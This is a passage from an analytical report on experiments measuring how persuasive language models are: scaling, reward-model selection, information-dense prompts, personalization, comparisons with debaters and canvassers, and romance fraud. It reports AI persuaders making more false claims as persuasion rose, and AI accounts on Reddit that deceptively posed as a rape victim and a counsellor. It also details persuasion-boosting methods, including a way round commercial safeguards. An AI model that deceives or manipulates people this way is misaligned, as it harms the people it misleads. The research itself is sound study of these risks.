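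The evidence that persuasion might level off was weaker. GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus were not significantly more persuasive than a model with 7 billion parameters. Of the several other curves the researchers fitted, the best was a log-logistic curve, which is S-shaped and flattens towards a maximum. It implied that a model with 30 trillion parameters, 100 times the assumed size of the largest ones tested, would gain only 1.25 points. A power law, which does not flatten, implied a gain of perhaps 5 points. When the researchers left out each model in turn and predicted its result from the others, the average error was 1.40 for the log-logistic curve and 1.51 for the power law. Another measure of fit favoured the log-logistic curve more clearly, but ruling out a gain that could decide elections would still mean relying heavily on that one curve.

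Hackenburg and colleagues also examined why larger models were more persuasive. They gave each message a "task completion" score out of 3, based on whether it was in mostly correct English, addressed the right issue and argued for the right side. Models that averaged 2 or less seemed to persuade nobody. Among models above 2.5, persuasion rose steeply with the score. No other feature they measured, including length, readability and emotional language, reliably predicted persuasion. After they adjusted for task completion, larger models had no statistically significant advantage. The two largest models already had perfect scores, so an even larger model could not score higher.

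The researchers treat this explanation cautiously because they could not randomly assign a model's size or its score. The score also stops at 3, so it cannot distinguish a competent argument from a brilliant one. It helps explain why very small models fail, which is largely because they write incoherent or irrelevant messages, but it is much less useful for explaining how a good message could become better.

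*Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion with large language models* (2024), the first draft of the study, described "an imminent ceiling" for static messages. The published version was more cautious. It said that models "may soon reach an effective ceiling", and stressed that this applied to readers who see one message from a model that nobody has trained to persuade. It put the ceiling at about 12 points and warned that special training might raise it.

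Their data already suggested that the choice of message might matter more than the size of the model. After accounting for issue, model and size, the true effects of individual messages had an estimated standard deviation of 3.4 points, compared with 1.0 for models. If messages' effects follow a bell curve, the best of 12 should beat the average by about 5.6 points, nearly twice the gain from a tenfold increase in size. This exaggerates what a good model could achieve, because some of the variation probably comes from small models that wrote nonsense. Still, anyone who could predict which message would work best would have a cheaper way to persuade people than building a larger model.

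### From one message to a conversation

An early study by Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, found that neither conversation with an AI nor customized messages were clearly more persuasive than a generic message.

A much larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), found otherwise. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, talked to a model instructed to persuade them, and rated it again. They could stop after two turns without losing their fee, but on average they continued for seven turns and nine minutes. The control group had no persuasive conversation.

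A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved readers by 6.1 points, and a conversation with it moved them by 2.94 points more. The researchers describe this as a 41% increase, although 2.94 is 48% of 6.1. For GPT-4.5, a message moved readers by 6.9 points and a conversation added 3.60, an increase of 52%. People in a conversation also read more text and spent longer on the subject, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of being able to reply.

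One month later, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained, so an effect of 9 points would shrink to between 3 and 4. A similar share lasted in the experiments on candidates, and a much larger share in the conspiracy experiments.

### Size compared with training

For conversations, Hackenburg and colleagues measured scale by the computation used in a model's initial training. Each tenfold increase added 1.59 points (interval 1.07 to 2.13). They also tested a flexible curve that could have captured shrinking gains, but it did not predict the results better than the logarithmic one.

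The gain of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in computation may be nearly equivalent to the single-message study's 2.9 points per tenfold increase in parameters. Training a model with ten times as many parameters on ten times as much text takes about 100 times the computation, and 2.9 points per hundredfold increase is about 1.5 per tenfold increase. The comparison is rough, since not all developers increase text and parameters together.

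The gain from scale was clear only when the researchers controlled post-training. This stage shapes how a model behaves, after pre-training on huge amounts of text has given it general knowledge. Among open models that the researchers post-trained in the same way, a tenfold increase in scale added 1.83 points. Among models that their own developers had post-trained, it added 0.32, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85.

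Two versions of GPT-4o, released in August 2024 and March 2025, show how much the second stage can matter. They were probably the same size, but the newer one was 3.50 points more persuasive in a direct comparison. Its average effect was 11.8 points, compared with 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for xAI's Grok 3, although both of those models are probably much larger. OpenAI has not explained what it changed, so outsiders cannot tell which part of the training increased persuasion or whether OpenAI intended it to.

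### Choosing among twelve replies

The researchers tried two kinds of post-training meant to increase persuasion. In the first, they trained open models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first experiment. This added 0.26 points, which could easily be chance.

The second method used a reward model, which scores another model's possible replies. The researchers trained a version of GPT-4o on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a participant's opinion would change. At each turn of a new conversation, the system then did the following:

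1. The persuading model wrote at least 12 possible replies.
2. The reward model predicted how persuasive each one would be for this participant at this point.
3. The participant saw only the reply with the highest score.

Choosing the best of 12 candidate replies added 2.32 points to the open models' average effect of 7.3. For models that OpenAI and xAI had already post-trained, it added only 0.63 points to an average of 9.8. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write more consistent replies. If all 12 make nearly the same argument, choosing the best one makes little difference.

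Writing many more candidates would not help much either. If the replies' effects follow a bell curve and the reward model ranks them perfectly, the best of 12 is on average 1.6 standard deviations above the mean and the best of 1,000 is 3.2, so doubling the gain would take more than 80 times as many replies. The researchers compared only replies written under the same instructions, and they expect that choosing among more varied replies, written under different instructions, would work better.

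The reward model raised the persuasive effect of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, from about 6 points to about 9, which matched the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. In the University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), lead author Kobi Hackenburg says that very small models can be fine-tuned to match huge proprietary ones. The researchers warn that people with limited computing power could use such methods to avoid the safeguards on commercial models.

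The experiment only partly supports that warning. The small model wrote the replies, but a version of GPT-4o chose them. Imitation training, which would have needed no second model, added almost nothing. Someone without a commercial model would have to train a different reward model, using many conversations in which people's opinions had been measured. A smaller reward model might work nearly as well, but this experiment did not test one.

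### Prompts and the number of claims

Anyone who can use a chatbot can also change its instructions, or prompt, at no cost. The researchers randomly assigned one of eight prompts to each conversation. The basic prompt, which only told the model to be as persuasive as it could, had an average effect of 8.34 points. The most effective prompt, which told the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, had an average effect of 10.60 points. The next-best prompt was 1.37 points better than the basic one.

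Prompts based on deep canvassing did worse than the basic prompt, as did prompts for moral reframing, which ties a position to the listener's own values. The findings from the doorstep experiments on deep canvassing may still hold, since those volunteers were trying to reduce prejudice against a group, while these models were arguing about policies. A sympathetic question or a story may also mean less to people when it comes from a machine. And a model that uses its first few turns to ask questions has fewer left for arguments.

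To find out why the information prompt worked, the researchers counted the factual claims in about 91,000 conversations. Prompts that produced more claims tended to be more persuasive, and each extra claim was associated with a gain of 0.30 points (interval 0.23 to 0.38). The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under the others. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasive effect across all conditions, and 75% for models post-trained by their developers.

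However, the number of claims cannot explain all of the gains in persuasion. On open models, the reward model added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, this should have added about 0.35 points, but the actual gain was 2.32. The reward model was probably also selecting for something else, perhaps how well a reply answered the participant's last objection. A prompt that asks for facts may also change a model's tone or the order of its arguments, so some of the effect attributed to the number of claims may come from those changes.

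Hackenburg and colleagues infer that AI could outperform even elite human persuaders because it can produce so much information almost instantly. Later trials tested this against champion debaters.

### Personalization

In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found that messages GPT-4 tailored to individual readers were persuasive, but their effect was not statistically different from that of generic messages. GPT-4 tailored each message using information about the reader, and people who worry about AI persuasion often expect it to work by exploiting this kind of data.

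The larger conversation study tested three methods of personalization. The researchers put a participant's initial rating and reasons into the prompt, trained models on conversations that included personal details, or gave those details to the reward model. The details included age, education, party and trust in AI. On average, personalization added 0.43 points (interval 0.22 to 0.64) to an effect of 8.5, and no method added more than 1 point in any experiment.

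*Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) nonetheless calls personalization "a decisive factor". It relies on an experiment in which Salvi and colleagues had 900 participants debate GPT-4 or another person. GPT-4 with personal information about its opponent had 81% higher odds of persuading them than a human without that information. But this comparison changes both the persuader and the information, so it cannot show how much of the advantage came from personalization.

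Personal data such as age and party may add little because people who disagree will usually say why during the conversation, and the model can then answer their objections. The result also fits Coppock's argument that people respond to the same information in similar ways, since tailoring helps most when different people need different messages.

The table shows what each change added, in points on the 100-point scale.

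| Change | Effect before the change | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation instead of one message, GPT-4o | 6.1 | 2.94 |
| Conversation instead of one message, GPT-4.5 | 6.9 | 3.60 |
| Newer post-training of GPT-4o | 8.6 | 3.50 |
| Reward model, open models | 7.3 | 2.32 |
| Reward model, developers' own post-trained models | 9.8 | 0.63 |
| Information prompt instead of basic prompt | 8.3 | 2.29 |
| Ten times more computation (predicted) | 10.6 | 1.59 |
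| Personalization | 8.5 | 0.43 |

The gains come from different comparisons, so adding them together would not give the effect of making every change at once.

### The strongest combination, and its accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues separately estimated the effect of the best combination of AI model, training, prompt and personalization. They used a statistical model to predict how persuasive each combination would be, then selected the 500 conversations with the highest predictions. They based each conversation's prediction on data that excluded that conversation, so none was selected just because its own result happened to be high.

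The selected conversations had an average effect of 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 across all conditions. Among participants who initially disagreed with the position, the effect was 26.1 points, compared with 15.2 across all conditions. These participants had more room to move on the scale, but 26 points is still much larger than any average effect in the advertisement tests.

The most persuasive conversations were also less accurate. The models made 22.5 claims per conversation, about four times the usual number, and 30% of these claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. An AI model with web search rated the claims for accuracy, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages.

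Several changes that increased persuasion also reduced accuracy. With the information prompt, 62% of the newer GPT-4o's claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other prompts. The newer GPT-4o was about 13 percentage points less accurate overall than the older one. The reward model reduced accuracy by about 2 percentage points in open models. Imitation training made models about 5 percentage points more accurate but not significantly more persuasive.

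False claims may have been a side effect of making so many claims, rather than the reason people changed their minds. Conditions with more false claims were not more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. Telling one model to use invented information did not significantly increase its effect either, but the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points, so it was a weak test of how persuasive determined lying could be. The conspiracy experiments were a better test, and they showed no consistent advantage for lies.

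### What 100 times more computation would add

If the fitted line continues, models trained with 10 times the computation of the leading models of early 2025 would be 1.59 points more persuasive, and models trained with 100 times as much would be 3.19 points more persuasive. These gains would raise the effect from 10.6 points to 12.2 and 13.8. To gain 10 points from scale alone, developers would need about two million times as much computation.

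The 13.8 points are not a limit, since the best combination of existing models, training and prompts had already reached 15.9 in the same study. The line predicts the effect of increasing scale while everything else stays roughly the same. It cannot predict the effect of a new training method, and the newer GPT-4o gained more from its post-training than the line predicts for a hundredfold increase in scale. The line must also stop describing the results at some point, because the rating scale has a maximum and the line does not.

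The line also covers only short written conversations about British politics with people who had agreed to take part in a study. It includes no month-long conversations and no attempts to change what people do.

The 2024 forecast may still be right about static messages. GPT-4.5 used perhaps five or six times as much computation as GPT-4o, and its messages moved readers by 6.9 points, compared with 6.1 for GPT-4o's, though the two were tested in different experiments. The forecast was about 200-word messages, and it would be a mistake to apply it to text in general.

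### Newer models and reinforcement learning

More recent models seem to be more persuasive. In the 2026 conspiracy experiments, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 each changed belief by at least 4 points more than standard GPT-4o, whether they argued for a theory or against it. That is more than the fitted line predicts for 100 times the computation. However, these experiments measured belief in conspiracy theories rather than opinions on policy. The newer models also differ from GPT-4o in training as well as size, so the comparison cannot show what caused the improvement.

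Researchers are also using reinforcement learning to train models to persuade. The model holds many practice conversations, receives a numerical reward when it succeeds, and becomes more likely to repeat what worked. Because this training changes what the model writes, it could increase persuasion more than using a reward model, which can only choose among the 12 replies the model has already written.

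Practice with real people is slow and expensive, so some researchers have models practice on another language model instead. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), a model with 3 billion parameters became significantly better at persuading a simulated listener, but the leading models still outperformed it.

*Implicit Beliefs as Scalable Process Rewards for Strategic Persuasion* (2026) describes a way to reward progress during a conversation. If $B_t$ is the simulated listener's belief after turn $t$, on a scale from −1 to +1, the reward for that turn is

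$$r_t = \frac{B_t - B_{t-1}}{2}$$

If the listener's belief moves from −0.4 to 0 and then to +0.2, the model earns rewards of 0.2 and 0.1, which add up to half the total change of 0.6. The model therefore earns none of this reward for agreement the listener already had, or for prolonging the conversation without changing the listener's belief. The researchers add a separate reward for the final outcome.

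A simulated listener may be swayed by arguments that would not persuade a person, and a model trained against one may only learn to exploit that listener's weaknesses. Success in such tests shows that the training can work against another model, but it doesn't measure how much the trained model would persuade people. The reward model in the British experiments is more informative because researchers trained it on real changes of opinion and then tested it on new participants.

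## AI against canvassers and champion debaters

A 10- or 15-point shift in a chatbot experiment is hard to judge without knowing what a skilled person could have done with the same participants in the same time. Scientific American's *AI Can Now Debate with Humans and Sometimes Convince Them, Too* reports on an early system, Project Debater, which IBM built to argue against people in live debates. Noam Slonim of IBM Research said that across 80 topics it was "still somewhat inferior on average" to expert human debaters.

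### Comparisons before 2026

By 2025, language models and people were about equally persuasive, on average, in experiments that compared them directly. In *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) searched five databases for such experiments and found seven studies that met their criteria, with 17,422 participants and 12 comparisons. They converted each result to Hedges' g, a standardized effect size corrected for small samples. The average was 0.02 in the models' favour, with an interval from −0.048 to 0.093. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 28, the average lead is about half a point and the top of the interval is under 3 points.

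However, the results varied a lot, and about three-quarters of that variation reflected real differences between the studies rather than chance. Five of the 12 comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and seven tested a single message instead of a conversation. Two measured only how persuasive readers thought a message was. Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the differences with a statistical model that included the AI system, the format and the subject. Their estimates suggested that AI did much better against people in conversations than in single messages, but also that GPT-3 was more persuasive than GPT-4, which is hard to believe. They warn that an analysis with so few studies may be fitting noise.

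*When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), one of the seven studies, paid its human persuaders for success. In the experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, and the others chatted with either a human persuader or the model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each question, the researchers randomly told the persuader to argue for the correct answer or the wrong one. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

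| How often quiz takers chose the answer their partner argued for | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Paid human |
|---|---|---|
| All questions | 67.5% | 59.9% |
| When that answer was correct | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| When that answer was wrong | 45.7% | 35.4% |

These figures overstate persuasion because many people would have chosen the same answer anyway. Quiz takers who worked alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 55.1% when Claude argued for the wrong answer and to 62.4% when a person did. Claude therefore persuaded about 22% of those who would otherwise have been right, and human persuaders about 11%.

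Claude led human persuaders by about 13 points on the first question of the quiz, but its lead shrank by about a point with each further question, while the humans' performance stayed steady. Quiz takers seem to have learned to distrust Claude. After someone stayed at least 80% sure of the correct answer while Claude argued for the wrong one, their compliance with Claude fell from 73% to 61%. Resisting a human persuader in the same way had no significant effect on later compliance. An experiment with one short conversation may therefore overstate how much an unreliable AI could persuade someone who keeps talking to it.

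The human persuaders were also weak, despite the bonuses. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, compared with Claude's 70. A second model, DeepSeek v3, did not reliably beat the same people overall, although it was better at arguing for wrong answers.

### Finding stronger human opponents

For *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues looked for the best human persuaders they could recruit. The paper, posted as a preprint in June 2026 and revised later that year, reports four preregistered experiments with 6,923 participants and 18,978 conversations.

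In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten British policy positions, such as keeping the monarchy, legalizing assisted suicide or raising the state pension age. Each position also stated a drawback. The one on the monarchy, for example, said that it "costs taxpayers". Software then randomly paired each participant with a human or an AI for a typed conversation, without saying which. The two sides took turns, and the participant could leave after the second turn. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers instructed the AI models to rely on information, the approach that had worked best in the earlier British experiments, which tested larger models and special training.

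The researchers compared every kind of persuader with a control group that chatted with ChatGPT-4o about a neutral subject before rating the position again.

They recruited four kinds of human persuader:

- Random laypeople were 132 online survey workers. They earned £12 an hour, and the top tenth received a £10 bonus.
- Selected laypeople were 87 top performers from a tournament. In four rounds over three weeks, 1,154 survey workers held 9,475 conversations, and the most persuasive advanced each time.
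- Elite debaters were 56 people who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They included four world champions and 11 continental champions.
- Professional canvassers were 19 people from a British fundraising firm, with a median of about 10,000 career conversations.

In the first experiment, the researchers measured the tournament's winners again in new conversations, so lucky tournament results did not inflate their scores.

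Selected laypeople, debaters and canvassers all competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Selected laypeople and debaters also earned a bonus for each conversation of £15 multiplied by their effectiveness relative to AI, which averaged about £8 for selected laypeople and £8.50 for debaters. Canvassers earned £140 an hour instead of this bonus. The debaters had the most help. They chose the ten positions by vote, had three weeks' notice, spent about eight hours on paid research and practised on about five participants each.

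The table gives the effects in points on the 100-point scale. The coached debaters are the 43 elite debaters who returned for the second experiment.

| Persuader | Effect compared with control | 95% interval | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 3.3 to 6.1 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.4 to 8.5 | 5.9 |
| Selected laypeople | 7.2 | 5.8 to 8.7 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 6.8 to 9.7 | 4.6 |
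| Coached elite debaters | 9.7 | 7.7 to 11.8 | 4.1 |
| AI | about 13.9 | | |

AI's effect was 13.9 points in the first two experiments and about 12.9 in an analysis that added the third. AI's leads over the first four groups come from the larger analysis, so they are about a point smaller than if they were calculated from 13.9.

Training and selection clearly helped people persuade. Debaters were nearly twice as persuasive as random laypeople, but AI's lead over the debaters was larger than the debaters' lead over the laypeople. Canvassers had far more experience than the best survey workers but did about as well. Most of that experience was probably in speaking, and here they had to type about policies outside their usual subject.

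AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was larger among participants who initially disagreed with the position. It was 8.7 points for those a quarter of the way up the range of initial ratings and 3.7 points for those three-quarters of the way up. The lead was also somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue. No individual human was reliably more persuasive than the average AI conversation.

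In the first two experiments, participants were slightly more likely to drop out of a conversation with a human than one with an AI. This could have biased the comparison if the people who left had been unusually easy or hard to persuade. Hackenburg and colleagues calculated how much selective dropout could have changed the result, and AI remained more persuasive even in the case least favourable to it.

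### Coaching the debaters and slowing the AI

The second experiment tested two ways to close the gap. The first was to coach the debaters on the AI that had beaten them. In two four-hour sessions, they could practise against it, read its instructions and review their own past conversations, each marked with how far it had shifted the participant's views. They could also see what the AI would have written in their place at any point in a transcript.

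The debaters adopted part of the AI's style. Their messages became 19% longer, and they made about 1.6 more factual claims per conversation, an increase of 54%. Their average effect rose by 1.0 point, with an interval from −0.5 to 2.5, so it is unclear whether the coaching helped. Eight hours is also a short time to change habits formed over an average of nine years of competition, so the result is weak evidence about what a year of such training could do.

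The second change was to shorten and slow the AI's messages. In the first experiment, debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds to write. The AI's averaged 294 words and appeared in less than a second. Over six messages, a participant would read about 1,760 words from the AI and 320 from a debater. The researchers therefore created a constrained version of the AI, whose messages averaged 51 words and took about 92 seconds to appear.

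Models do not reliably obey a word limit, so the researchers adjusted the limit every day. If $\bar{E}$ is the debaters' average length, $\bar{M}_t$ is the model's average up to day $t$, and $p_t$ is the share of conversations already collected, the next target was

$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t \bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Suppose the debaters averaged 54 words and a model had averaged 60 over the first half of its conversations. The new target would be (54 − 0.5 × 60)/0.5, or 48 words, which would bring the final average down to 54.

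When limited to human length and speed, AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6). These limits reduced the AI's effect by 4.2 points.

This result makes the headline finding weaker evidence that AI can persuade beyond the limits of human writers. If AI had found words more powerful than any human could write, it should have kept at least some of its lead in 51-word messages, but those were only about as persuasive as messages by some of the best debaters in the world. A team of human writers with plenty of time might be able to produce the longer messages too. But the constrained models were still instructed to concentrate on information, which may be a poor strategy in 51 words. Models with instructions or training suited to short messages might have beaten the debaters.

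The tie is also of limited comfort to anyone worried about real chatbots, because nobody will force them to write at human speed.

### Did the facts make the difference?

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute AI's lead mainly to the amount of information it supplied. The unconstrained AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation, and the constrained version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI conversations, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) explained 89% of the variation in persuasive effect.

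Participants' ratings of their partners fit this explanation. Slowing and shortening the AI's replies lowered ratings of its arguments and of how much participants had learned by nearly 12 points each. Ratings of how well participants felt understood and how much they enjoyed the conversation fell by only 6 or 7 points.

But the correlation cannot prove that the claims caused the persuasion. The groups differed in many other ways, including how much they wrote, how fast they replied and how fluent they were. Groups that write more usually make more claims, so the number of claims partly reflects other differences that come with length. There were also only thirteen groups, and only four consisted of human persuaders. Randomly assigning the constraint gives stronger evidence, but it changed length, delay and the number of claims together.

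The number of claims does not seem to be the whole explanation. If 1.6 extra claims were a 54% increase, the debaters made about three claims per conversation before coaching and fewer than five afterwards. The constrained AI made about 12 but was no more persuasive than they were. With the constrained conversations included, the researchers estimated that humans were 1.4 points more persuasive than AI at the same number of claims, although the interval ran from −0.1 to 3.0. Debaters may have chosen better facts or used each one more effectively.

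The conspiracy experiments also complicate the explanation, because a model whose replies were about half as long persuaded people at least as well as the standard version. Perhaps half the usual length still left enough room for the relevant evidence, while a limit of 51 words did not. A better test would fix the length and speed of the replies and randomly vary only the number of claims.

Accuracy seems to have mattered much less than the number of claims. Some models were more accurate on average than the human persuaders and others were far less accurate, but the number of claims, whether true or false, explained nearly all of the variation between groups.

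Listeners in the conspiracy experiments often could not tell good evidence from bad during the conversation, which weakens a reassuring interpretation of the results. In July 2026, Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* quoted the psychologist Tom Stafford, who thinks persuasion by facts is "good news for human reasonableness". In his view, if persuasion requires evidence, what people can be persuaded of will ultimately depend on what someone can reasonably claim about the world. That would be true if listeners could make this distinction.

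### Raising money for charity

The fourth experiment measured a small action instead of an opinion. Participants talked to Claude Opus 4.6, to one of 18 canvassers or to the control chatbot, and could then donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The canvassers came from Appco UK, whose team had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI had instructions to explain in concrete terms what a donation achieves, because in earlier research dense information had changed people's actions less than their opinions. The median conversation lasted 10 minutes.

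In the revised version of the paper, talking to the AI raised the share of the bonus that people donated by 21.3 percentage points compared with the control group, or about 21 pence per person. Talking to a canvasser raised it by 6.6 points. The first version reported increases of 17.2 and 6.4 points, and described the AI as "nearly 3x more effective". Summaries such as Clark's in *Import AI 462* repeat the older figures.

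The ratio is less certain than the AI's lead. In the first version, the interval for the canvassers' effect ran from 0.0 to 12.8 points, so the true ratio could have been well under two or extremely large. The AI's lead in that version was 10.8 points, with an interval from 6.4 to 15.1.

The test was also very different from the canvassers' usual job. Appco UK's figures work out to about £36.50 per donor, roughly 500 times the 7 pence that a canvasser added in the experiment. People who have just earned an unexpected pound may give some of it away for reasons that would not persuade them to give £36.50 of their own money. Linch (2026) says in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an analysis for the research group Forethought, that the paper substantially overstates its results for this reason.

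Participants in the first version's analysis rated the AI above the canvassers on seven ways of encouraging a donation, six of which it had not been told to use. These ratings do not show which method worked. Participants also found the AI more empathetic and enjoyable, and someone who liked a conversation is likely to rate everything about it more highly.

### Five to ten months later

In September 2026, the researchers invited all participants to a follow-up survey. This was about ten months after the conversation for most participants in the first two experiments, and about five months after it for those in the canvassing and donation experiments.

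| Persuader | Immediate effect | Effect at follow-up | Durability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 | 15% |
| Humans | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |

AI's lead over humans had therefore shrunk from 5.6 points to 1.5. When participants in the donation experiment received a new £1 bonus, the researchers detected no lasting effect on how much of it they gave.

The researchers did not preregister the follow-up, and people who answer a survey ten months later may differ from those who ignore it. Still, the decay is consistent with the fading in earlier political experiments with AI. An average of 1.9 points from one short conversation many months earlier could matter in a close contest. But a campaign that wanted the whole 13 points on election day would have to hold the conversation shortly before, or repeat it. None of these experiments tested whether repeated conversations on the same issue would add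 to the effect or only restore it.

### What "beyond expert humans" means here

Current AI systems can change opinions more than expert humans can when both are strangers to the participant, type their arguments and have about 15 minutes. The evidence covers ten British policy issues that the debaters chose, and donations of up to £1. The evidence is strong within those conditions because AI beat every group of people by a clear margin.

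The conditions favoured AI in some respects. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep AI-generated text out of the human conversations, and persuaders could not type while waiting for a reply. A campaign worker who answers text messages can paste in a prepared paragraph, and a debater with a library of good answers might have avoided much of the disadvantage in speed. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge this. They add that AI's advantage over strangers may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, and that people may persuade better by voice, on video or in person. Other researchers have found that video persuades only slightly better than text in political messages, but courtrooms and negotiations also differ from text chats in ways other than the medium.

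The researchers have shared their data and code, so outsiders can check the statistics, but they can read only 24 of the conversations. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the study, withholds the rest partly because transcripts labeled with how persuasive they were could help someone train a more persuasive model. This makes it harder for critics to judge, for example, whether the debaters argued well.

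The most common criticism concerns attention. Stafford notes that 14 minutes of sincere engagement may be more than most people give to opposing views in their daily lives. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs between $48 and $75 per persuaded voter once the cost of reaching people is included, compared with $100 for traditional campaign methods. At those rates, a campaign could persuade 1.3 to 2.1 times as many voters for the same money, which is a useful but limited advantage.

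Linch goes further and places current AI between the median person and the median professional at persuasion, broadly defined to include diplomacy, building relationships and shaping public opinion. Linch calls the experimental set-ups "contrived" and gives more weight to the fact that AI persuasion seems to have changed the world little so far. That is reasonable evidence about AI's present influence but weaker evidence about its ability, because few people may have tried to use these systems for serious persuasion, and successful attempts may go unnoticed.

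One experiment suggests that AI can also persuade people who weren't paid to take part. Linch describes how researchers in Zurich secretly ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds. The accounts seem to have ranked around the 98th percentile compared with real users. They also lied freely, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor, and the researchers scrapped the study after a backlash. The forum's users had asked for counterarguments, so this experiment doesn't show that AI can get people's attention either.

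The human results may be more informative about the upper limit on persuasion than the AI's. The strongest combination in the earlier British experiments had a larger effect than the AI's 13.9 points, though on a different set of issues. The new finding is that champion debaters, with weeks of notice and money at stake, managed only 8 to 10 points in the same kind of conversation. The best human performance is therefore too low an estimate of the limit for a short typed conversation.

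The AI models were Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, ChatGPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. By autumn 2026 each developer had released a newer model, and these may well be more persuasive. But if AI's lead comes mainly from supplying more information than a person can type, writing faster would add little, because participants can read only so much in 14 minutes. Further gains would have to come from choosing better facts and arguments or from keeping people in conversation for longer.

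## Romance fraud and chatbot-linked delusions: influence over weeks of text

The AI experiments described so far usually gave each participant a single conversation of less than 15 minutes. Outside the laboratory, some people exchange messages with a stranger or a chatbot every day for weeks, and a few of them give away their savings or come to believe that they must kill someone. The evidence on these long exchanges comes mainly from crime reports and donated chat logs, which cover almost only people who came to harm.

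### Romance fraud

In romance fraud, a criminal pretends to want love or friendship in order to take someone's money. The criminal contacts a stranger, often on a dating site or by text message, and sends friendly messages for weeks or months. After gaining the victim's trust, the criminal asks for money, now often as an investment.

The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, reports that losses to romance scams rose by 22% in 2025, to $1.48 billion. Its alert prints "million", but that must be a mistake, because Global Dating Insights' *Romance Scams Outpace Other Fraud Types at $1.16 Billion* gives FTC figures of 55,604 complaints and more than $1.16 billion in losses for the first nine months alone. The alert also gives a loss of $2,020 per person, which is almost certainly a median, since an average that low would require more than 700,000 victims. In the third quarter of 2025,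 the median loss was $2,218, but more than 11,200 people reported losing $398 million, an average of about $35,500 each, so a minority of victims lose very large sums.

The FBI's internet crime centre received 23,159 complaints of romance and confidence fraud in 2025, with losses of $929 million, up from 17,910 complaints and $672 million in 2024, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026). Adding the FBI and FTC totals together could count some complaints twice, because the FTC's database also includes reports from other government agencies, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Americans lost a record $15.9 billion to scams in 2025, FTC says*. Australians reported romance-scam losses of A$28.7 million in 2025, according to the National Anti-Scam Centre. In Britain, romance scams rose by 23% that year, according to Payments Industry Intelligence's *UK fraud losses reach four-year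 high*.

Victims can go on believing the story after they have begun to pay. Cryptocurrency investment fraud, which often begins with the same kind of friendly contact as romance fraud, cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. The FBI runs an operation to find and warn victims of this fraud. Of the 3,780 it notified that year, 78% did not know they were being deceived. One was about to sell her house to invest $500,000. The FBI estimates that its warnings saved victims $226 million, which suggests that many stopped believing the story when a credible outsider contradicted it. However, the estimate depends on how much they would otherwise have sent, which nobody can observe.

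Text is only part of what causes these losses. The gangs also use photographs, brief video calls and fake investment sites, and sometimes let a victim withdraw a little real money early on. Still, most of the work is writing. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people from inside such operations, most of them human trafficking survivors whom gangs had forced to send messages. In one operation of about 300 people, 87% of the staff handled the approach and the trust-building. All 34 insiders interviewed about AI said they used ChatGPT every day, so recent losses partly reflect text that a language model translated, polished or drafted.

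### The people who never answered

To know how well fraudsters persuade, we would have to divide the number of victims by the number of people approached. Nobody outside the gangs knows how many people they approach, because the gangs do not publish their records and someone who deletes a stranger's message usually has no reason to report it. The number of victims is also incomplete. An FTC official says in The Spokesman-Review that reported losses are only a fraction of the real ones.

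In 2025, 200,675 people reported scams of all kinds to the Australian government's Scamwatch service, and 28,202 of them, or 14%, had lost money. That percentage covers only people who filed a report, so it isn't the success rate of scams. It would fall if everyone who ignored a suspicious message reported it too, even though the fraudsters would be no less persuasive.

Suppose investigators find 1,000 victims of a fraud. The table shows how much their conclusion depends on how many people the fraudsters contacted.

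| | 100,000 people contacted | 100 million people contacted |
|---|---|---|
| Victims | 1,000 | 1,000 |
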